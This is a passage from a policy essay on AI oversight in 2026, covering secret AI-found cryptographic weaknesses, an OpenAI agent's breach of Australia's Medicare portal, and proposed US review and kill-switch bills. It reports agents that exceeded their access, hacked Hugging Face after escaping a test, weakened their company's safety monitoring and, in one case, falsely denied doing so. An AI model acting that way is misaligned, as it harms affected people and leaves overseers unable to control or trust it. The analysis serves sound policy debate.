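The practice works best when one organisation owns the product and can repair it within months, but nobody owns the mathematics in which Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses. In the Australian case, the company whose agent caused the breach also held much of the evidence.

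### The weaknesses in encryption

Anthropic had published earlier discoveries openly. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November the company published a theoretical attack on two new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said that attack wasn't practical.

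The companies handled the other discovery differently because it affects cryptography already in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had "promptly reported" them to the US government. They withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings and said they were strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks of this kind.

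Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Anthropic found the flaw in October and that OpenAI largely replicated the discovery in November. Elliptic curve cryptography lets a phone and a bank's server agree on a secret key over a connection that others can read. The newspaper's unnamed sources called the discovery a serious attack that didn't need a quantum computer. One said it seemed to affect only a weaker version of the technique.

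A weakness can be serious without being an immediate danger. For a typical elliptic curve with keys of *n* bits, the best previously published general attack takes about 2<sup>n/2</sup> steps, or 2<sup>128</sup> for the common 256-bit keys. A new attack that needed only 2<sup>100</sup> steps would be about 270 million times faster, but a machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would still take about 40,000 years. If the attack needed 2<sup>80</sup> steps, the same machine would finish in about two weeks. Officials and the companies haven't published the real figure, so outsiders can't tell how much the word "immediate" should reassure them.

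### Who heard what, and when

| Who | When (2026) | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| The US government | "Promptly" after a discovery reportedly made in October | The weaknesses themselves |
| The NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency | By 3 December | Enough to call the discovery new and valid |
| Cloudflare | By 3 December | A briefing that it couldn't describe in full |
| The public | 2 December | AI companies had found problems in some cryptography in use |
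| The public | 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI had found them, in the underlying mathematics |

If the October date is right, the public warning came between one and two months later. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports, without naming his sources, that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had already been telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics.

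On 2 December the NSA advised operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, new methods designed to resist quantum computers. It described a "significant threat", according to the text quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). The same day, the NSA, CISA and ONCD said jointly that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. The statements are compatible because systems bought now may stay in use for many years, but together they were hard to interpret.

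Many readers also confused the secret discovery with the one Anthropic had published two days earlier. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's advice to the published paper, although that paper concerned the standards the NSA wanted people to adopt. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, cleared this up the next day, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He said the secret discovery concerned algorithms currently in use and that his agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. He didn't expect criminals to be able to use it. When asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, he said those were questions "for NSA".

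Meanwhile, rumours had spread that attackers would soon be able to break into banks. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, many of which depend on elliptic curves, fell sharply. In *The world is not ending*, by Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), an unnamed US official says "The world is not ending" and adds that people don't need to hoard food. The companies and the White House coordinated their statements on 5 December, but they could have avoided some of the alarm by explaining on 2 December that the published paper was a separate matter.

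Secrecy didn't fully protect the withheld details either. By 3 December the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had concluded from the NSA's advisory that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack ran on ordinary computers. The Times report four days later supported his conclusion. Any useful warning has to identify what people should replace, and attackers can use that information to decide where to look.

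### A flaw with no owner

A company can patch a flaw in its own encryption software, but if the flaw is in the mathematics, every company that uses the algorithm has to replace it, in everything from web browsers to bank terminals. Telling that many companies privately would effectively make the flaw public.

A 90-day deadline would also be far too short. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and they have more money and expertise than most organisations. According to Otto, the US government's deadline for federal systems is 2030. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of that year. If the finders waited until everyone had finished, they might have to keep the method secret for four years or more, and another laboratory could well discover it in that time.

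Replacing the algorithm doesn't protect old messages. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A hospital that changes its encryption next month can protect the records it sends afterwards, but not the ones a foreign intelligence service copied five years ago. Those are protected only while the attack is secret or takes too many resources to carry out. This is a good reason to withhold the attack method for longer than usual, but not to withhold advice about which systems organisations should replace first.

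The companies had sensible reasons to tell the US government first. It sets many of the standards that other countries use, and the NSA employs people who can judge a new attack. But the NSA also seeks foreign secrets, so it might prefer that some countries were slow to replace a weak algorithm. Ordinarily, whoever finds a flaw sets a deadline for publishing it, which limits how long anyone can secretly exploit it. Anthropic and OpenAI have announced no deadline for publishing the method, and they consult the government on "what to disclose and when". The NSA did warn the public, and sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei.

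### When a report leads to a request to stop

VandeHei also reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because officials feared China might steal it. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, cites a Reuters story in which two unnamed people said Anthropic had held back since October and Google had nearly stopped in November. OpenAI's pause became public at the end of November. The Times described a narrower request, that Anthropic and OpenAI leave further research to small teams that work closely with the NSA.

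According to the Reuters story, the NSA was also considering rules that would:

- require security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work;
- limit what commercial users could do with AI to find weaknesses in encryption;
- give the agency a first look at significant findings.

On 8 December, the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). It did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). One US official told the Times that the agency didn't believe it had the legal authority to impose binding restrictions.

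The case for limiting AI encryption research is that a country with enormous computing resources could use a stolen method to read years of stored secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI reply that laboratories outside the United States also do this research, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry leaders and independent experts agree that controls on research would damage national security.

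The reported dates support the companies' position. If Anthropic paused in October and OpenAI still reached much the same result in November, stopping one laboratory did little to contain the discovery. That argument is weaker if OpenAI already knew what to look for, which the word "replicated" doesn't rule out. Restricting who sees a finished attack, and what ordinary customers can ask a model to do, is easier to justify than stopping the research. If a government stops the research, it may not learn what the next model can do until a rival finds out. Requiring clearances would also exclude many of the foreign researchers at American laboratories.

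A company has less reason to report a discovery if it expects to lose a line of research as a result. VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, which he doesn't name. If he is right, telling officials about a discovery can have consequences well beyond the voluntary framework in EO 14409.

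### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that the government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government has since been planning tougher rules for AI.

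Coordinated disclosure doesn't justify a delay like this. A finder keeps a flaw from the public to give the owner time to fix it, which only works if the owner knows about it. Until someone told Australia about the breach, officials might not have known that they needed to close the hole, check whether anyone else had used it, and find out whose data the agent had reached.

The remedy depends on how much of that time passed before OpenAI noticed the breach. If the company noticed late, it needs better monitoring of its agents. If it knew in June and waited, it needs a rule about whom to notify and how soon. A fine for late reporting would help only in the second case, and might discourage companies from looking closely for breaches.

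Data breach laws usually require the organisation that held the data to report the breach. A health agency can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed, so the company whose agent broke in should also have to report it. EU law already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and some US states have their own reporting laws. Australia's agreement with Anthropic to share findings about new models was little help with an incident at a different company.

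### OpenAI's published cases

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later it described two more recent cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported that OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

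Another AI company was breached in July, when OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI admitted in a late August report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the breach, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

These publications are useful, and OpenAI deserves some credit for describing failures it can't explain. But the company chose which cases to publish and when. The figure of 19 doesn't show how often its agents misbehave, because outsiders don't know how many tasks the agents carried out or how many incidents OpenAI missed or left out. Another developer may look safer than OpenAI only because it publishes nothing.

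### Who can check

Outsiders can check some cryptographic discoveries easily. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the keys. An attack that only saves some time, like the one on AES, is harder to check. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that the proved statement matches the claimed result.

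No one can do either check publicly while an attack is secret. For the elliptic curve weakness, the main outside confirmation comes from the NCSC, which heard about it from the US government. OpenAI's replication is further evidence, especially if OpenAI worked independently.

If the attack is practical, the companies could prove it without revealing the method. An outside cryptographer would create a new pair of keys, publish the public one and ask Anthropic to work out the private one. If full-sized keys would take too long, the companies could use shorter ones to show how much faster the attack is than known methods. Foreign governments would also learn from the test that the search was worth funding, which may be why nobody has announced such a test.

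Checking an incident takes evidence from both the AI company and the owner of the affected system. OpenAI has records of what its agent did, while the portal's owner has records of who connected and what data left the system. Each set may contain details missing from the other, but many organisations delete such records after a few months. If the incident is reported late, the government may have to rely on the company's own account of the breach.

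Governments can also hear about incidents and discoveries from someone other than the developer. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak, and Amazon's chief executive mentioned it to the White House. Victims can also discover break-ins themselves, and more may do so now that the NSA, CISA and CAISI have published advice for organisations on preparing for and managing AI incidents. But a small agency is unlikely to work out from its own records that the intruder was an AI agent, or whose agent it was, so it will probably still depend on the developer to tell it.

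## Should the law require government review, and on what terms?

US officials already have a say in when the most powerful AI models come out, but Congress has never set the terms. Critics on the left and the right call this licensing in practice, and the description fits at least one launch, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The main bill before Congress would let the Commerce Department suspend a dangerous model for an initial period of up to 45 days, and would require the department to give reasons. The bill would not require companies to let officials test a model before release. Congress hasn't passed that bill or any rival.

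### Is this already a licensing system?

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it acts, and officials can refuse. EO 14409 disclaims any such requirement for AI models. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress article that one exists anyway, because the administration sets the standards and decides who gets a model early and when the public gets it. He writes that these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. In his view, the export order against Fable 5 showed other developers what could happen if they didn't cooperate. Conner used the same label, "de facto" licensing, in Lawfare in October.

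*What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, makes a similar argument. It complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a licence. A newsletter essay, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, adds that incentives can make a voluntary system compulsory without any threat. For example, a developer that takes part can offer its model to banks and utilities with the government's endorsement, while one that stays out may have to explain to those customers why it did.

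A White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). That could be true even if officials dictate who gets early access, as CNBC's sources said, because choosing a model's first users is different from approving its public release. But OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released it to everyone only after officials had reportedly given "the green light".

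For later models, the main evidence of refusals is VandeHei's report, which doesn't name the models or his sources. No developer is known to have refused a request and released its model without being punished, which would be the clearest test. According to the administration, Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5 in June, and the export order followed within hours.

### The case for keeping it informal

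Speed is the best argument for the present arrangement. EO 14409 gave officials 60 days to write a framework, and they finished on time. The main bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would rely on private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. If it became law on 1 January 2027, the department would have until 30 June to write the licensing rules. If the department licensed its first verifier on 1 October, the largest developers would have until 1 October 2028 to hire one. Leading companies will probably have released many models by then, although the bill's emergency powers could be used before the verifiers are in place.

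Officials can also change an informal system more easily than a law. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and the Commerce Department could raise that number but not lower it. If a company found a way to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it. The NSA's classified test measures hacking ability, so it could flag that model regardless of how much computing power was used to train it.

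Not all companies have welcomed this flexibility. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Politico report that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now considered his improvised restrictions worse than anything Biden had proposed. The executives have a commercial interest in saying so, but their complaint is reasonable. A company could work out from Biden's order whether it had to report a model, whereas OpenAI had no published rule from which to work out that GPT-5.6 needed to wait.

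Another objection is that any approval system invites political control, because a company waiting for permission has a reason to please the people who grant it. A statute wouldn't remove this danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would make the final decision on an emergency order. The secretary would appoint a new under secretary for AI security and would have to consult that official, but could overrule their advice. Howard Lutnick, who signed the Fable 5 order, would have made the decision under the bill too. But officials can already stop a model, and they face few constraints when they do, so the fear of political control is a good reason to define and limit that power in law.

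### What has gone wrong, and what might

Critics say the present system involves favouritism, helps large firms and threatens free speech. They have shown some harm, but many of their worst examples are hypothetical.

The government's index of withheld records shows that officials secretly approve a model's early users, but nobody has shown that they picked a political ally or rejected an opponent. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who holds up one company's model while letting through the model of a rival, perhaps one in which his family has invested. That could happen under secret rules, but there is no evidence that it has.

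The government's treatment of Anthropic is the nearest real case. The two courts that heard the company's Pentagon cases disagreed about whether the government had punished it for its speech, and no court examined the motives behind the Fable 5 order. Even Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar. The record better supports the charge that officials retaliated in a procurement dispute than the charge that they abused model reviews.

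Large firms have had better information about the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the August preview. Smaller laboratories complained, but none has publicly shown that it lost a launch or a customer as a result. The framework may help some of them, because it reportedly covers only leading closed models.

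The evidence on speech is weaker still, with no public example of an official demanding that a company change a model's political answers before release. Conner fears that this could happen in secret, and points to Trump's executive order against "woke AI". That order shows official interest in what models say, but it concerns the models that federal agencies buy and doesn't set a condition on public release. However, if officials did make such a demand, the secrecy of the process would make it hard to discover.

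### The proposals side by side

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on the same day. Both bills will expire if they don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

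Anthropic has drafted a bill and shown it to lawmakers. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October, and the company confirmed it was genuine, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, proposes improvements to the existing voluntary system. At the state level, California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

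| | Who tests | What triggers action | Who can block a model, and for how long | What a court decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO 14409 | Government agencies, if the developer agrees | A classified threshold for hacking ability | Nobody under the order, but Commerce has used export controls | For export controls, mainly whether officials clearly exceeded their powers |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers with a Commerce licence | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | The commerce secretary, for 45 days and then 90 at a time | Whether a final order is arbitrary or unlawful |
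| AI Kill Switch Act | No required testing | An incident that has already happened | The homeland security secretary, with no time limit | Appeals to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with Commerce | An imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | A judge, at the government's request | Whether the risk justifies a block |
| FAS proposals | Federally funded research centres | The same threshold as EO 14409 | Nobody | Nothing new |
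| SB 53 | The developer | A new model, or a serious incident | Nobody | Whether the developer owes a fine |
| RAISE Act | The developer | A new model, or a serious incident | Nobody | Whether the developer owes a fine |

Neither House bill gives government testers a right to use a model before release. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would report at least every six months and would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. But a developer could launch a model between reports without anyone's approval, as long as it published its own risk assessment by launch day.

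Verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This test is more lenient than it sounds, because on simple arithmetic a model with a 1% chance of causing 1,000 deaths, or ten deaths on average, would pass if it were also expected to save eleven lives through better medical care. A careless verifier could lose its licence, but people harmed by the model couldn't sue the verifier unless it had committed wilful misconduct.

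### How the FRONTIER Act would have handled Fable 5

Under the bill, Lutnick would have needed to find, at least provisionally, that Fable 5 presented an imminent catastrophic risk to issue the Commerce Department's June order. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, harmful conduct without human oversight, or a model escaping control.

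The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so "imminent" is a weaker requirement than it seems. A model that could help someone disable hundreds of hospitals might already pose such a risk, even if nobody was planning an attack.

Lutnick would have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there was no time. He would also have had to describe the danger in reasonable detail and state the conditions for lifting his order. Anthropic says the actual letter contained no specifics.

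If Lutnick had issued a provisional order on 12 June, Anthropic could have requested a hearing by 22 June. The department would then have had 30 days to decide, and would have had to prove its case. But Lutnick could have chosen the hearing officer, and no court could have reviewed the evidence until he issued a final order. The provisional order would have expired by 27 July at the latest. The real controls lasted only 18 days, so under the bill Anthropic might also have got its models back without a judge examining the facts.

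The bill lets courts hear constitutional claims earlier only if they challenge the constitutionality of the emergency power itself or the secretary's authority. A company that accepted that the power was constitutional but believed a particular order punished it for its speech might have to wait. Given Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon, Congress should let courts hear those claims earlier too.

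The bill would also stop officials, including the president, from using any other law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This provision was probably meant to prevent another improvised order like the one in June, but officials could still give a different reason. Lutnick's letter, for example, cited the danger that foreign military intelligence services might get the models, which doesn't depend on 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A court would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

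### A shutdown law for a different problem

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the AI Kill Switch Act as a response to an OpenAI model's hack of Hugging Face and to the Fable 5 affair, in which Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law". The bill's text doesn't fit either event well.

The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown only after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage would also count. A jailbreak that researchers report before anyone has misused it probably would not count, so the bill wouldn't have authorised the Fable 5 order. The Hugging Face hack fits the definition better, but the bill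 excludes incidents during structured testing. Because the model had escaped from a test, lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion still applied.

In other respects the bill is very broad. OpenAI's October cases, in which agents weakened the company's safety monitoring, might count as covered incidents even though nobody was hurt. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and a request left unanswered for five days would count as refused. Ignoring an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

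The bill's more useful requirement is that large developers be able to slow down or switch off their models. That ability would help in an emergency no matter who had the power to order a shutdown.

### Why Anthropic's draft angered its allies

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act have similar thresholds for harm but put the burden on different parties. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government can act first and a court can review its decision later. Anthropic's draft would let a judge in Washington, D.C. halt a model only if it posed an imminent, catastrophic risk, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a licence.

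Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He is probably right about how quickly the government could act, since Commerce took Fable 5 offline within hours and without going to court. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that some advocates were "viscerally angry". Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, which it called "not precise enough". It told Politico that the draft reflected proposals it had been making since June.

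A weaker criticism is that Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their own evaluators. The draft would allow this only if the payment didn't depend on the results, and the FRONTIER Act has the same rule for the annual audits it would require of large developers.

The harder question is whether a judge should have to agree before the government takes a model offline. Waiting for a judge may give an attacker time to use a dangerous model, but acting first may mistakenly deprive hospitals and businesses of a tool they depend on. Congress could let an order take effect immediately but expire after perhaps ten days unless a judge approved it. That would preserve most of the speed of the June order and require the government to show its evidence early enough for a ruling to make a difference.

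### Improving the voluntary system

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. The group wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The group also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, so that a hospital or software company could tell whether it qualified.

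These centres already have secure buildings and specialist staff, and AI companies don't fund them. But they depend on government sponsors, often the Defense Department, which spent much of 2026 in court with Anthropic, so they would be a better check on industry influence than on political pressure. The administration could probably adopt this plan without a new law, and publishing the criteria for partners would deal with much of the concern about favouritism.

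Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested a different body in July. Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* describes his plan for a US-led standards organisation and compares it to FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers. Treasury Secretary Bessent reportedly helped review a version of the plan. Such a body could hire experts at industry salaries, but allies might hesitate to accept standards from an American organisation funded by AI companies.

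### What the states already require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require disclosure, but neither state gives officials a chance to approve a model before release. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours and will set up an oversight office in its financial regulator.

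These laws would still miss some incidents that governments want to hear about. SB 53 generally counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal probably wouldn't have qualified. The FRONTIER Act would cover any loss of control and require reports within 72 hours, but those reports would go to the Commerce Department, with no duty to tell Australia. Moran has also introduced a separate federal bill on incident reports, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

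The FRONTIER Act would replace much of what the states have enacted. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the act is meant to replace. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and set rules for their own purchases. Their attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

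This is much narrower than the sponsors' first draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have frozen state AI laws for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal safety framework proposed so far, but thought its effect on state laws made it harmful overall. The FRONTIER Act answers part of his objection. But *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that nothing ties the limits on states to the new federal duties. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the limits on states could survive, and developers might face neither set of rules.

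### What the Constitution and administrative law allow

The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to require permission before someone speaks. Courts have not settled how far this protects an AI model, since nobody reads a model's weights for their meaning. A person who uses a model to write an essay has a stronger claim to protection for the essay. A law restricting a model because it can break into hospital computers would therefore be easier to defend than one restricting it because of its political answers.

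If courts did treat the release of a model as speech, the review procedure would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that censors must decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and allow a prompt decision by a judge. The FRONTIER Act sets short deadlines and makes the government prove its case at a hearing, but it delays review by a judge, which may be the Act's weakest point in court.

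Calling a system voluntary doesn't always protect it from a constitutional challenge either. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors notices about titles it considered objectionable. It had no power to punish them, but its notices mentioned possible prosecution, and police officers visited to check what the distributors had done. The Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional censorship. An AI company could cite the case if officials threatened it over what its model says. The case would be less useful against a request based on the model's hacking ability.

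A permanent approval system without a statute would also face a problem under administrative law. The Supreme Court expects clear authority from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance, and since 2024 judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Lutnick's use of a 2018 export statute to control ordinary conversations with a model would be vulnerable on both grounds, if a court reached them. Congress could solve this by explicitly granting a limited power.

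Agencies must also normally publish a proposed rule, accept comments and explain their final decision. They can skip this for general policy statements that bind nobody, and for military and foreign affairs. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, objects that nothing requires officials to disclose how they assess models. The more officials treat the optional framework as binding, the harder it is to defend that secrecy. The FRONTIER Act would require public comment on every regulation, which takes time but would give small developers the same chance as OpenAI to read the rules.

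### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have started to give outside evaluators access without a law requiring it. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

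Evaluators embedded in a company can see risks that a test shortly before release would miss. Anthropic's staff used an early version of Mythos for six weeks before the public announcement, and a model can do harm in that time if it gets out of control or someone steals it. Embedded evaluators may also notice if the company plays down its own test results, which officials would struggle to learn from a briefing.

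Anthropic compared the METR staff to examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's authority, because bank examiners have legal powers and the bank can't send them away, while METR has access by agreement and can't stop a release. Its staff may also lack the classified knowledge that the NSA brings to a test, and a developer that distrusts outsiders can refuse to let them in.

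Embedded evaluators can therefore complement government testing well, but they are a poor substitute for it. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar role in law, with access to unredacted records and a duty to report to the government as well as the company. The largest developers would still choose their own verifier and might look for a lenient one, so the Commerce Department would have to be willing to revoke verifiers' licences. It would also need enough qualified organisations to license. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests there aren't many.
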